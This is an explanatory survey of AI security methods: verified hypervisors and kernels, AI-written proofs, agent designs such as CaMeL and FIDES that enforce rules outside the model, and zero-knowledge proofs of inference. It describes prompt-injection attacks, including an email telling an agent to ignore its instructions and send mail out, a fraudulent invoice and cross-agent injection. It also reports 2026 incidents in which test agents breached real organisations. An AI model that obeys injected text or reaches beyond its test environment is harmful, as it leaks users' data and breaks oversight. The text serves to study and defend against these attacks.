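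Isolation between customers in a commercial cloud is closer to the AI case. In December 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced the *Nitro Isolation Engine*, a verified component for its hypervisor with about 260,000 lines of models and proofs. It is now available on all AWS servers with Graviton5 processors, and the models and proofs have grown to 330,000 lines. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* describes it as part of the first formally verified hypervisor in a commercial cloud.

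AWS moved isolation into a new, small program, the isolation engine, rather than try to verify its existing hypervisor, which also contains device drivers and business logic. It then took the corresponding privileges away from the hypervisor. The hypervisor still controls which virtual machines are created and when they run, but only the isolation engine can perform operations that touch a customer's data, and it checks every request from the hypervisor.

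The engineers wrote the engine in a subset of the programming language Rust that excludes features that are hard to reason about. They gave each operation a contract that states what must be true before it runs and what will be true afterwards. For example, if the engine receives a request to turn on a virtual processor that is already on, it must return a particular error code and change nothing else. The team also proved confidentiality using a version of noninterference.

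The proofs do not yet cover everything the engine does. According to Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, they cover the calls for starting, running and shutting down a virtual machine, and they assume a correct Rust compiler and correct hardware. *Formally Verifying a Production Hypervisor* (Becker, Chong and colleagues, 2026) lists the management of PCI devices among the parts still to come. PCI usually connects a server to its AI chips, so this gap matters more for AI than for most other uses. Outsiders also need access to the code and proofs to check the result, and AWS says it plans to make both available to third parties for review.

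### Language models as proof writers

High costs have restricted full verification to small, critical programs. Its supporters now expect those costs to fall, because most of the money goes into writing proofs, which AI can increasingly do. For the seL4 kernel, for example, the abstract specification took four person-months and the kernel-specific proofs took eleven person-years. As with proof-carrying code, nobody has to trust the AI that writes the proofs, because a proof checker verifies them.

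Unfixed bugs may also be becoming more dangerous. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, warn that AI helps attackers find vulnerabilities and that AI-written code can spread new ones. The industry, government and civil society leaders they consulted ranked formal verification of security properties ninth among the most important priorities for AI security. One co-author co-founded a company that sells tools for monitoring AI agents, and the paper discloses that the company could profit from this recommendation.

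The most relevant test of AI's ability to write such proofs uses seL4 itself. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model on about 200,000 explanations of single steps in existing seL4 proofs. They then gave it theorems from the project, with the relevant definitions and previously proved lemmas, and checked its proofs with Isabelle. The model proved 341 of 660 theorems, or 51.67%. The best earlier result on seL4 was 27.06%, which GPT-4 achieved on a different selection of 340 theorems. The new model also proved 53.88% of 451 theorems from three other security projects.

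This is impressive for such a small model, and larger ones may do much better. But it does not mean that AI could have done half the work on seL4. Zhang and colleagues gave the model theorems that people had already formulated, along with useful lemmas, whereas much of the original effort went into discovering which invariants to prove. The theorems the model failed to prove may also be the ones that took people longest. Zhang and colleagues kept the test proofs out of their own training data, but the seL4 proofs have been public for years, so the model they started from may have been trained on some of them.

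The test also covers only a small part of the project. *PROMISE* (2026), which describes another AI system for proving seL4 theorems, counts about 66,900 theorem-style statements in the repository, roughly a hundred times as many as Zhang and colleagues tested. PROMISE builds a proof incrementally, looks up related material as it goes, and keeps several partial proofs in case one fails. Zhang and colleagues' model writes the whole proof at once, which avoids the computing time of repeated exchanges with Isabelle.

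Models without such specialised help can do far worse. *Can Open-Weight LLMs Produce Kernel-Verified Coq Proofs?* (2026) reports a pilot study with six freely downloadable models and 100 theorems in Coq, another proof assistant. On the first attempt, the best model proved 12 theorems and three models proved none. Of the 600 attempts, 21 succeeded, covering 15 different theorems, including 11 that the study's baseline method had not solved. Training on the project's own proofs may explain much of the gap between the two studies, though the theorems and the proof languages also differ.

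Evaluators have to watch for shortcuts in proofs. Isabelle's "sorry" command lets people leave a gap in a proof to fill later, so Zhang and colleagues counted only proofs without such placeholders. The Coq study checked accepted proofs for forbidden constructs.

A weak specification is more dangerous, because a wrong program can then have a valid proof. Suppose an AI system has to write a program that sorts a list of patients by age, and the specification requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and the checker will accept the proof that it does. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same patients as the input. If the same AI writes the specification, the program and the proof, a person still has to notice the omission.

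Even when proofs become easier to produce, people therefore still have to read the specifications. seL4's abstract specification is about 4,900 lines of Isabelle. Klein and colleagues concede that a cynic could say their proof only shows that the code has the same bugs as the specification. They reply that the specification is easier to reason about than the code, and the later security theorems gave them a way to test it. This approach works well for a kernel, where experts broadly agree on what isolation means. It would be harder for a large application whose users want different things.

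### The containment incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents under test reached systems outside their test environments several times. In August, the evaluation organisation METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July. In the same month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

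In its disclosure, Anthropic identifies the fault as a misconfigured test environment. A verified kernel or hypervisor would not by itself have protected against this, because it enforces whatever permissions people give it.

The case for verified software still holds after these incidents, but they show that verification has to cover the configuration too. In some versions of seL4, it partly does. Developers can describe in a formal language which component may access what, and a verified program sets up the system to match that description when it starts. This rules out mismatches between the description and the running system. If the description gives a test agent access by mistake, the agent will still get that access, because the proof only shows that the system matches the description.

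Verified isolation would be more useful against an agent that looks for bugs in the isolation software, since a proof also covers the cases that testers missed. But even correct isolation and careful configuration leave some harms possible. If an agent needs to read patient records and send email to do its job, the kernel has to allow both, so something other than the kernel has to stop it from emailing the records to a stranger.

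## The case for agent designs that enforce rules outside the model

An agent is a language model that can call tools, which are functions for tasks such as reading email or sending money. The model outputs a request for a tool call, and ordinary software carries it out or rejects it. Supporters of secure agent designs want this software to enforce rules, so that a manipulated model can request a harmful action but not perform it. Unlike a kernel, the software can apply rules based on where an email's contents came from and who will receive it.

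### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, a model reads text supplied by an attacker and treats it as an instruction. Simon Willison and others coined the term in the summer of 2022, according to *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026). In the indirect form, which matters most for agents, the attacker hides the instruction in a web page, document or email that the agent reads. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. In one of the emails, an attacker has told the agent to ignore its instructions and send the top email in the mailbox to an outside address.

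The attack works because the agent's software adds the result of each tool call to the conversation, then feeds the whole conversation to the model as a single string. The developer's rules, the user's request and the stranger's email all arrive in the same form, and the model has only its training to tell them apart. Better training and filters make the attack less likely to succeed, but they don't guarantee that it will fail.

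In 2023 Willison proposed using two models, one to call tools and the other to read untrusted text, so that neither does both. The two best-known secure designs, Google DeepMind's CaMeL and Microsoft's FIDES, build on this idea.

### How CaMeL handles a payment

CaMeL (2025) is short for "capabilities for machine learning". Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

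1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. It sees no emails, web pages or other untrusted data.
2. An interpreter, which is an ordinary program, runs the plan and calls the tools.
3. If the plan needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model, which has no tools. The interpreter stores the answer in a variable, and the privileged model never sees it.
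4. Every value carries labels that record its sources and who may read it. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities, though unlike seL4's capabilities they do not grant rights by themselves.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy. This is a Python function that examines the tool, its arguments and their labels, and then allows or denies the call.

Suppose a hospital clerk asks an agent to pay the invoice that Meadow Supplies emailed this morning. The privileged model might write this plan:

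```
email = find_email("today's invoice from Meadow Supplies")
invoice = ask_reader("Find the account number and amount", email)
send_money(recipient=invoice.account, amount=invoice.amount)
```

An attacker has broken into the supplier's mailbox and written the email. In it, he first tells the agent to send him the hospital's patient list. This fails because the plan has no step that sends a list to anyone, and the model that reads the email has no tools.

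The email also says that the supplier's bank details have changed and gives the attacker's account number. The quarantined model extracts that number. The interpreter follows the clerk's plan exactly and is about to pay the attacker, so separating the two models is not enough.

The labels stop the payment. The account number came from an email, which makes it tainted, meaning that it depends on untrusted data. Nikolaou and colleagues give a suitable rule for payments:

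if the tool is send_money, neither the recipient nor the amount may be tainted.

The interpreter therefore blocks the call. The agent could instead take the account number from the hospital's supplier register, and the clerk could type in the amount. A looser rule might allow the amount to come from the email, but then the attacker could inflate the invoice.

CaMeL detects the problem only when it reaches the last line. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the plan before any tool runs. It turns the plan into a finite set of states and uses a model checker, a program that searches all paths through those states for one that breaks a rule. If the checker finds one, CaMeLoT sends a description of the path to the privileged model, which tries to repair the plan. CaMeLoT can also enforce rules about a whole run, for instance that the agent must eventually close every incident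 ticket it opens. It treats loops as if they could repeat any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

### How FIDES uses labels

CaMeL writes the whole plan before it sees any data. In FIDES, the planning model chooses one tool call at a time and sees the results, but the software replaces any untrusted part with a variable name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without seeing its contents.

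Costa and colleagues attach two labels to each piece of data. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted, and anything that depends on untrusted data is itself untrusted. The confidentiality label is the set of people who may read the data. If Ana, Ben and Carl may read one document, and Ben, Carl and Dina may read another, then only the people in both sets may read a text that draws on both:

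{Ana, Ben, Carl} ∩ {Ben, Carl, Dina} = {Ben, Carl}.

FIDES has two basic rules. The agent may take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the decision and its arguments are based on trusted data. It may send information only to recipients who are permitted to read it. In the payment example, the first rule blocks the transfer because the account number is untrusted. Developers can relax this rule for particular arguments, such as the body of a message.

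Sometimes the planner's next step depends on what a variable contains. The planner can read the variable, but all its later decisions then count as untrusted. It can instead send the quarantined model a query with a fixed set of answers. If the query is whether any email requests a meeting, an attacker controls only whether the answer is yes or no. That single bit can't carry an instruction, so a policy may allow the planner to act on it.

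*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes PRUDENTIA, Microsoft's successor to FIDES. PRUDENTIA enforces the same rules as FIDES but also gives them to the planner, so that the planner can look for a permitted route instead of attempting an action that will be refused.

### What the designs guarantee

CaMeL provides control-flow integrity. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines this as keeping the agent's tool calls within a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data can determine which branch of the plan the interpreter takes, but it cannot add a branch. CaMeL also checks every tool call against its policies.

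This guarantee rests on an argument from the design rather than a machine-checked proof, and the software does not fully provide it. *The LLMbda Calculus* identified a gap in how CaMeL's interpreter tracks labels, and Peters-Gill and colleagues confirm that it also affects their own extension. Suppose a plan sets "urgent" to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if an email mentions an emergency. If the email does not mention one, the line that makes the change never runs, and the variable can keep its trusted label even though the email determined its value. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends replacing the restricted Python with a simpler language designed for security, in which such flows would be easier to analyse.

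For FIDES, Costa and colleagues prove a confidentiality property called explicit secrecy. Let d₁ and d₂ be two versions of the agent's stored data that differ only in their secrets, and write d₁ ~ d₂. Let g be the combined effect of the tool calls in a run. Explicit secrecy requires that

if d₁ ~ d₂, then g(d₁) ~ g(d₂).

This resembles the noninterference theorem for seL4 but is weaker, because it applies the same sequence of calls to both versions. An observer may still learn secrets from which calls the agent makes. If the agent books a room on the cancer ward only for patients with a certain diagnosis, the booking reveals the diagnosis. Costa and colleagues considered full noninterference too restrictive because it would essentially stop the agent from writing anything public after reading a secret. Their model also leaves out leaks through timing and message size.

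Both designs assume that the tools work as specified, that the labels are correct and that the planning model is trustworthy. The last assumption limits the claim that the guarantees hold whatever the model outputs. In CaMeLoT, for example, any value that the planner writes directly into the plan counts as trusted. A malicious planner could steal money by writing in its own account number. The rule about tainted recipients would not stop this, but a fixed list of permitted payees would. The designs therefore protect a trustworthy planner from outsiders, but give much less protection against a planner that misbehaves on its own.

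### Security and usefulness on the benchmarks

Researchers usually test these systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings and about 35 goals that an attacker might pursue through injected text. Costa and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o to compare FIDES with an unprotected agent and a simple agent that enforces the rules but can't hide data in variables. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking.

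| Setting | Unprotected agent | Simple agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

The unprotected agent completed about 82% of tasks and FIDES about 52%, weighted by the number of tasks in each setting, but FIDES reduced successful attacks from 152 to none. The attack counts exclude cases that the benchmark misjudged or the policies allowed.

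The zero is less impressive than it sounds because Costa and colleagues labelled a data field untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company deploying an agent does not know which fields attackers will use, and if it wrongly trusts one of them, the rules will not block attacks that use it.

Part of the lost usefulness came from GPT-4o's poor handling of variables, a problem that better models reduce. With OpenAI's o1 and no policy checks, FIDES was only 6.3% behind the unprotected agent.

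Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. They split AgentDojo's tools among several cooperating agents and switched off all policies, so the results measure only the protection of the plan. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% succeeded when each agent ran CaMeL separately. On a second benchmark on managing industrial equipment, CaMeL lowered task success by 21.6 percentage points on average and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models.

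The attacks that still succeeded all passed from one agent to another. In a demonstration, a user asks the agents to send Julie a Slack message summarizing job applicants. One agent reads the database, where an attacker has planted an instruction to email the data to an outside address. A coordinating agent includes the summary and the planted instruction in its request to a third agent, which sends messages. The third agent treats the whole request as trusted, and its planner adds a step that emails the data to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues propose Multi-CaMeL, which makes agents send instructions and untrusted data to each other separately. It stopped every attack in the test but lowered task success on the equipment benchmark by another 3.2 points.

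GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without any protection, but the benchmark's attacks are fixed, so this result doesn't show that good models will make these designs unnecessary. Peters-Gill and colleagues point to a large public competition in which attackers adapted to their targets and had some success against every frontier model they tried. Secure designs also need testing against such attackers. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) does this for one system that enforces rules outside the model. In its preliminary results, standard attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time and adapted ones 2.6%.

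### Who writes the policies

Someone has to decide which data the agent may trust and what it may do with the rest, which can be a lot of work. *AutoDojo* (2026) leaves CaMeL out of its tests on AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, because CaMeL would need extensive policies for each setting. *AgentDyn* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, did test CaMeL. No attack succeeded, but CaMeL completed no tasks with any model. The paper also reports that nearly all defences with near-perfect results on older benchmarks struggled on AgentDyn.

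Supporters reply that a few general rules can cover many tasks. Costa and colleagues used three for all of AgentDojo. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tests a rule that lets an agent read any file but stops it from sending email once both untrusted and sensitive data have entered its context. The rule blocked all five attempts to steal data, while a prompt telling the model not to leak anything blocked none of five.

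General rules still need accurate labels. Costa and colleagues use an email's sender and recipients to infer who may read it, and acknowledge that people may have shared the email more widely.

### When the task itself comes from untrusted text

If a user asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list that arrived by email, the agent's plan has to depend on what the email says. More than 40% of AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks depend on data in this way. Many of the banking tasks FIDES failed required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, as an attacker would also want it to do.

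Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen have this problem at every step. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) had the planner anticipate what might appear and write a branch for each possibility. The plans averaged 213 lines of code and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches on AgentDojo. At best, this design retained 57% of the performance of frontier models on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks.

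An attacker can still choose among the branches. Foerster and colleagues disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice, and the agent clicked on it because the plan included a step for closing cookie notices. Policies help little here because a click at given coordinates can do anything from closing a window to deleting a file. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) instead checks the web requests the agent's actions produce against an approved map of the site. It leaves open how to check the meaning of free-form text within a permitted request.

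### Users who approve everything

When a rule blocks an action, the software can ask the user to approve it. But people who see many such requests tend to stop reading them, and an attacker then only needs to wait for the user to approve a harmful action without checking it.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that information-flow rules reduce this problem, because many existing agents ask the user to approve every consequential action. On the AgentDojo benchmark with OpenAI's o3-mini, one such agent needed 48.2 approvals in total for the tasks it completed, while FIDES needed 18.8. PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of the tasks without any approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for the first agent.

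These figures measure how often the software would have asked users for approval. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that users would approve legitimate actions and reject malicious ones, and did not test this with real people.

PRUDENTIA also lets a user endorse a piece of data, which makes it trusted. For an emailed to-do list with ten items, the user endorses the email once instead of approving ten actions. This saves effort but makes that one decision more important. If the email contains an eleventh item that the user overlooks, the agent may carry it out too.

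### Wrong content that breaks no rule

An injected instruction can do harm without changing which actions the agent takes. Costa and colleagues describe an email containing an instruction for the quarantined model to produce an empty summary. The agent then sends the empty summary to the right person, as the user asked, without breaking any rule.

A stricter rule could require everything the agent sends to come from trusted data, but the agent could then no longer summarise email from strangers. Kolluri and colleagues also acknowledge that their rules do not catch a model's own mistakes, so some actions will need human review even when every policy check passes. In the hospital, a summary that gives the wrong dose carries the same labels as a correct one, so any policy based on those labels must treat them the same way.

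## The case for zero-knowledge proofs of inference and training

Rules outside the model limit what an agent can do, but users cannot rely on them to check which model the provider ran. Supporters of zero-knowledge proofs want the provider to prove this mathematically, so that anyone could check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting the operator or the chipmaker.

Sun, Li and Zhang (2024), in *zkLLM*, describe a typical use. Investigators want to know whether a new model produces illegal text, so they send it test prompts through an API. The developer could edit the answers, and it will not hand over the weights because they are a trade secret. A zero-knowledge proof lets it show that the answers are genuine without revealing the weights. Such proofs also protect honest providers, because a user who doctors a reply cannot produce a valid proof for it.

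### The exact claim

Four things are public: the model's architecture f, the prompt x, the answer y and the commitment c to the weights. The provider then proves this statement:

the prover knows weights W and a random number ρ such that commit(W, ρ) = c and f(x, W) = y.

The random number keeps outsiders from testing guesses about the weights against the commitment.

In *NanoZK*, a proof system that handles each layer separately, Wang (2026) defines integrity to mean that once the commitment c has fixed the weights, a malicious provider with realistic computing power has only a negligible chance of getting the verifier to accept any answer other than f(x, W). For a 32-layer model, Wang puts this chance at about 3 × 10⁻³⁷ if the underlying cryptography holds. This guarantee is much stronger than that of a statistical audit such as API-TAIL, which can miss a switch to the previous release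 of the same model. A proof would fail immediately after such a switch because the old weights do not match the commitment.

The claim covers only integrity, however. The provider still reads the prompt, and the committed model may be a bad one.

### Checking a multiplication without repeating it

Most of a transformer's work is matrix multiplication, and there is a quick way to check a matrix product. Suppose the prover claims that C = AB. The verifier picks a random vector r and tests whether

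C·r = A·(B·r).

The right-hand side never requires multiplying the two matrices together, only multiplying a matrix by a vector twice.

Proof systems calculate with whole numbers modulo a prime, which means that they keep only the remainder after dividing by that prime. Here is an example modulo 101:

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]], B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], claimed product C = [[19, 22], [43, 50]], r = (3, 5).

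On the left, C·r = (19·3 + 22·5, 43·3 + 50·5) = (167, 379), which leaves remainders of (66, 76). On the right, B·r = (45, 61), and A·(45, 61) = (167, 379), so the result is again (66, 76). If the prover changes the 50 in C to 51, the left side becomes (66, 81) and the verifier rejects the claim.

If the prover changes a single entry, the test misses it only when the matching entry of r is zero, which happens with probability 1 in 101. The probability is no higher for any other wrong product. Real systems often use much larger primes, of about 256 bits, which makes the risk negligible. Multiplying two matrices with 5,120 rows and columns in the ordinary way takes about 134 billion multiplications, while the check takes about 79 million.

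The prover must not learn r before it has settled on C. If it knew that r was (3, 5), it could add 5 to the first entry of a row and subtract 3 from the second without changing the product with r. The matrix [[24, 19], [43, 50]] is wrong, but multiplying it by r gives (167, 379), the same result as the correct matrix.

This test still requires the verifier to have all three matrices, including the secret weights. Proof systems therefore combine both the rows and the columns of C at random, which turns the claim about the whole matrix into a claim about a single number. That number is a sum of products, and the prover can prove the sum is correct without showing the verifier its terms.

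### The sumcheck protocol, round by round

Suppose a neuron has inputs (1, 2, 3, 4) and weights (5, 6, 7, 8). The prover claims that the sum of their products is 5 + 12 + 21 + 32 = 70.

First, both lists become formulas. Number the positions in binary as 00, 01, 10 and 11, and call the two digits a and b. The formulas

x(a, b) = 1 + 2a + b and w(a, b) = 5 + 2a + b

give the right input and weight at each position. For example, position 10 has the input 1 + 2 + 0 = 3. Every list has exactly one such formula in which no variable is squared, its multilinear extension. The formula also gives values for digits other than 0 and 1, and the protocol makes use of this. It runs as follows, modulo 101:

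1. The prover adds up the products x(a, b)·w(a, b) for b = 0 and b = 1, leaves a as a variable, and sends the result, p(a) = 17 + 28a + 8a².
2. The verifier checks that p(0) + p(1) = 17 + 53 = 70. It then picks a random value for a, say 10, and calculates p(10) = 1,097, which leaves 87.
3. The prover sets a to 10 and sends the product as a formula in b, which is q(b) = 20 + 46b + b².
4. The verifier checks that q(0) + q(1) = 20 + 67 = 87. It picks a random value for b, say 7, and calculates q(7) = 391, which leaves 88.
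5. Only one product remains to be checked. Since x(10, 7) = 28 and w(10, 7) = 32, the product is 896, which also leaves 88. The verifier accepts.

Suppose the prover claims that the sum is 71. The true p(a) would fail the first check, so the prover has to send a different formula, such as 17 + 29a + 8a². This passes, but at a = 10 it gives 97 instead of 87. The prover now has to defend a second false claim, and after the next round a third. The last claim is about a single product, and the verifier can see that it is false. The prover escapes detection only if the false formula and the true one agree at the random point in some round. Two different quadratic formulas agree at no more than two points, so the chance is at most 2 in 101 per round.

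Each round halves the number of terms. A sum of 5,120 products, padded with zeros to 8,192, takes 13 rounds. The prover must process all the terms, but the verifier makes only 13 short checks.

### From the answer back to the prompt

In the last step, the verifier needs two values, w(10, 7) and x(10, 7). It gets w(10, 7) from the commitment to the weights, as explained below. The value x(10, 7) depends on the neuron's inputs, which are the previous layer's outputs. The statement x(10, 7) = 28 is therefore a claim about that layer, and the prover can prove it with another sumcheck.

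The proof works backwards in this way from the answer to the prompt. The verifier knows the prompt, so it can check the final claim itself. This chain of sumchecks is called the GKR protocol, after its inventors, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) spell out one check that is easy to overlook. The prover's claim about the input to layer 40 must be the same claim that it then proves about the output of layer 39. Otherwise a provider could present 40 correct but unrelated calculations.

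In the original protocol, a layer could take values only from the layer before it, so the last layer's weights would have to be passed through the whole network. Qu, Sun and colleagues' *zkGPT*, a proof system for GPT-2, uses a later version in which each layer can read its weights directly.

Wang's prover instead commits to the values that pass between layers and proves each layer separately. The verifier checks that the output commitment of one layer is the input commitment of the next. Proving one layer at a time takes less memory, and different machines can prove different layers in parallel.

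### Lookup tables for everything else

Sumcheck handles additions and multiplications. Proof systems use lookup tables for the exponentials, square roots and divisions in a transformer. The prover and verifier agree on a table of all permitted input–output pairs, and the prover then shows that every pair it used is in the table, without revealing which pairs it used.

Suppose for simplicity that the table contains only the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3, and that the prover secretly used 1, 3, 3 and 0. It counts how often it used each table entry, which gives 1, 1, 0 and 2. Then the following equation holds for every X:

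1/(X+1) + 1/(X+3) + 1/(X+3) + 1/X = 1/X + 1/(X+1) + 0/(X+2) + 2/(X+3).

The secret values are on the left, and the table entries, weighted by their counts, are on the right. If the prover had used 4, the left side would contain the term 1/(X+4), which no choice of counts on the right can match. The verifier only needs to test the equation at one random X. Division also works modulo a prime. Both sides are sums, so the prover can use sumcheck again. For input–output pairs, the prover first merges each pair into one number, input + α·output, where the verifier picks α at random.

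Sun and colleagues built their lookup method, tlookup, on this equation because a GPU can compute all the fractions in parallel. Earlier methods mostly had to work through the values in sequence.

Lookup tables can become too large. After a multiplication, the system has to scale the result down before it applies an activation function. If there are 65,536 possible results and 65,536 possible remainders, a single table covering every combination needs about 4.3 billion rows. Sun and colleagues use one table for the results and another to show that the remainder is in range, which takes 131,072 rows in total.

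Softmax is harder because each output depends on all the scores, so no table could list every combination. The solution in zkLLM starts from the fact that

exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j) = exp(z_i − s), where s = ln Σ_j exp(z_j).

Once s is known, each output depends on only one score. The prover computes s, and instead of checking that calculation, the verifier checks that the outputs add up to one. A larger s makes every output smaller, so only one value of s passes, apart from a small allowance for rounding.

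The exponential then needs a table, which the system splits by digits. In decimal notation, for example,

exp(−3.47) = exp(−3) · exp(−0.4) · exp(−0.07),

so three tables with ten rows each do the work of one table with a thousand.

Qu and colleagues treat square roots and divisions similarly. To prove that the square root of 50, rounded down, is 7, the prover supplies the 7 and shows that 7² ≤ 50 < 8². Checking a result often takes much less computation than proving every step that led to it.

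All of this requires whole numbers, so the prover uses an integer version of the model. This surrogate can differ slightly from the floating-point model that the provider normally serves.

### Commitments and Fiat–Shamir

A hash would commit the prover to the weights, but the verifier also needs values such as w(10, 7) = 32, which the prover must prove without revealing the weights. A polynomial commitment fixes the whole formula w(a, b) and lets the prover later prove its value at any one point. zkLLM uses the Hyrax scheme, which represents the weights as points on an elliptic curve. The size of the commitment grows with the square root of the number of weights, and the size of each proof grows only with the logarithm of that number.

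Hyrax's security assumes that nobody can compute discrete logarithms on its elliptic curve, but a large quantum computer could. Xia and colleagues describe hash-based commitments as plausibly safe against quantum computers.

The sumcheck messages could also leak information about the weights, because the coefficients in 17 + 28a + 8a² depend on them. Zero-knowledge versions of the protocol mask the coefficients with random values, and Sun and colleagues report that this adds very little work.

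So far, the verifier has had to take part in every round, but the Fiat–Shamir method removes this requirement. The prover hashes everything it has sent so far and uses the output in place of the verifier's next random challenge. Changing any earlier message therefore changes the challenge. The hash input should include the commitment, the prompt and the answer, since the prover could otherwise choose them after seeing the challenge. The verifier later recomputes the hashes to confirm that the prover derived the challenges correctly.

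The proof is a single file that anyone can check at any time, such as a court examining a disputed answer years later. Qu and colleagues' proof for GPT-2 is 101 KB. Some rival methods require the prover and verifier to exchange gigabytes of data live, and their proofs convince only that verifier.

Fiat–Shamir also lets a cheater retry in private, varying its messages until the hash produces a favourable challenge. Modulo 101, this would take a few dozen tries, which is one more reason real systems use very large primes. The method also assumes that the hash function behaves like a random one, which is a standard assumption in cryptography but unproven.

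### zkLLM and DeepProve

Sun and colleagues' system, zkLLM, combines these parts for models with up to 13 billion parameters. The developer first publishes Hyrax commitments to the weights. For each prompt, the system runs the integer version of the model on a GPU. It proves the matrix multiplications with sumcheck, the activation functions with tlookup and the attention steps with the softmax method described above. The proof is smaller than 200 kB and took up to 15 minutes to generate. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) calls zkLLM a milestone because earlier systems had mostly handled much smaller image-recognition networks.

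zkLLM proves only one pass through the network, but a language model needs one pass for every token it writes. Suppose a user sends a 500-token prompt and receives a 500-token answer. If the provider proves each pass from scratch, the first proof covers 500 tokens, the second 501, and so on up to 999, for a total of 374,750 tokens.

Servers avoid most of this repetition with the KV cache. A proof could follow the same procedure, but it would also have to show that the server read the right values from memory at every step, which takes a lot of computation.

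*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) certifies the finished sequence instead of the process that generated it. The provider generates the answer as usual, then proves a single pass of the model over the prompt and answer together. A transformer calculates scores for the next token at every position, using only the text up to that position, so the scores at token 700 are the same as when the model had written only 700 tokens. If the provider uses greedy decoding, the proof then only has to show that each token of the answer had the highest score at its position. In the example, the proof covers 999 tokens instead of 374,750. If the provider picks tokens at random, the proof also has to fix the random numbers, or the provider could choose whichever likely tokens it prefers.

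As in the proof of the square root, the prover supplies the result and proves that it is correct without repeating the computation used to find it.

DeepProve covers all the operations in GPT-2 and in Google's Gemma 3, including a newer form of attention in which several queries share the same keys. It can also spread proving over many machines. Lagrange, which develops it, reports in its *engineering updates* that an early version proved 10 tokens of GPT-2 output, a later one proved full sequences of 1,024 tokens, and Gemma 3 followed.

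Gailly and colleagues call DeepProve the first system that efficiently proves complete LLM inference, and they say zkLLM is limited to particular components such as softmax. Six of the ten researchers work for Lagrange, and Sun and colleagues say that zkLLM covers the entire inference process. The two claims are easier to reconcile if "inference" means a single pass for zkLLM and generating a whole answer for DeepProve. zkLLM also handled far larger models. According to Xia and colleagues, the GPT-2 and Gemma 3 versions in the DeepProve tests have 124 million and 270 million parameters. DeepProve is therefore good evidence that inference can be proved for whole answers, but not yet for models of the size that people pay for.

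### Benchmark results of a secret model

A provider can also prove how well a secret model performs. Developers publish benchmark scores that outsiders often cannot check, and even if a score is correct, customers may receive a different model later.

In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) describe a way to prove both how a model performed on a test and that customers are getting the same model. The developer runs the model on a public set of questions and produces a proof for each answer. Every proof contains the same hash of the weights, so the answers must all come from one model. When a customer later receives an answer, the provider can prove that it came from a model with that hash. A hospital could use this to confirm that its model is the one that passed a medical exam.

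The developer has to decide how much to reveal. Publishing all the individual proofs takes less computation and lets anyone calculate further statistics, but competitors could train a copy of the model on the answers. Publishing one proof of the overall score takes more computation and hides everything else. A facial recognition system might then have a high proven accuracy overall but do much worse on some groups of people, and nobody outside the developer could tell.

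South and colleagues tested the method on several kinds of small model, including a handwritten-digit classifier and a language model. They also point out that the provider can answer immediately and produce the proof later, or only if someone challenges the answer.

A proven score is still misleading if the developer trained the model on the test questions. Liang and colleagues prevent this by putting the steps in a particular order:

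1. The auditor announces what it will measure and which results it will accept.
2. The developer commits to the weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test texts and sends them to the developer.
4. The developer proves what result the committed model achieves on them.

The usual measure is the model's loss, the sum of −log p over the tokens in the test texts, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A low loss means the model predicted the texts well. The auditor can also test fairness by comparing the losses on texts about two groups of people. A very low loss on a particular patient's letter would suggest that the model memorised it during training.

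zkLLMPoT proves nothing about how the developer trained the model, although its name stands for a proof of training. A developer who used stolen data could still pass. In return, the computation required for the proof does not depend on how long the training took. The paper's measurements cover the main transformer operations but not yet the full audit.

### Fine-tuning steps

Zero-knowledge proofs can also support a stricter claim, that a model came from a declared training procedure on a committed dataset. Liang and colleagues note that early practical proofs of this kind were largely limited to very simple models such as logistic regression.

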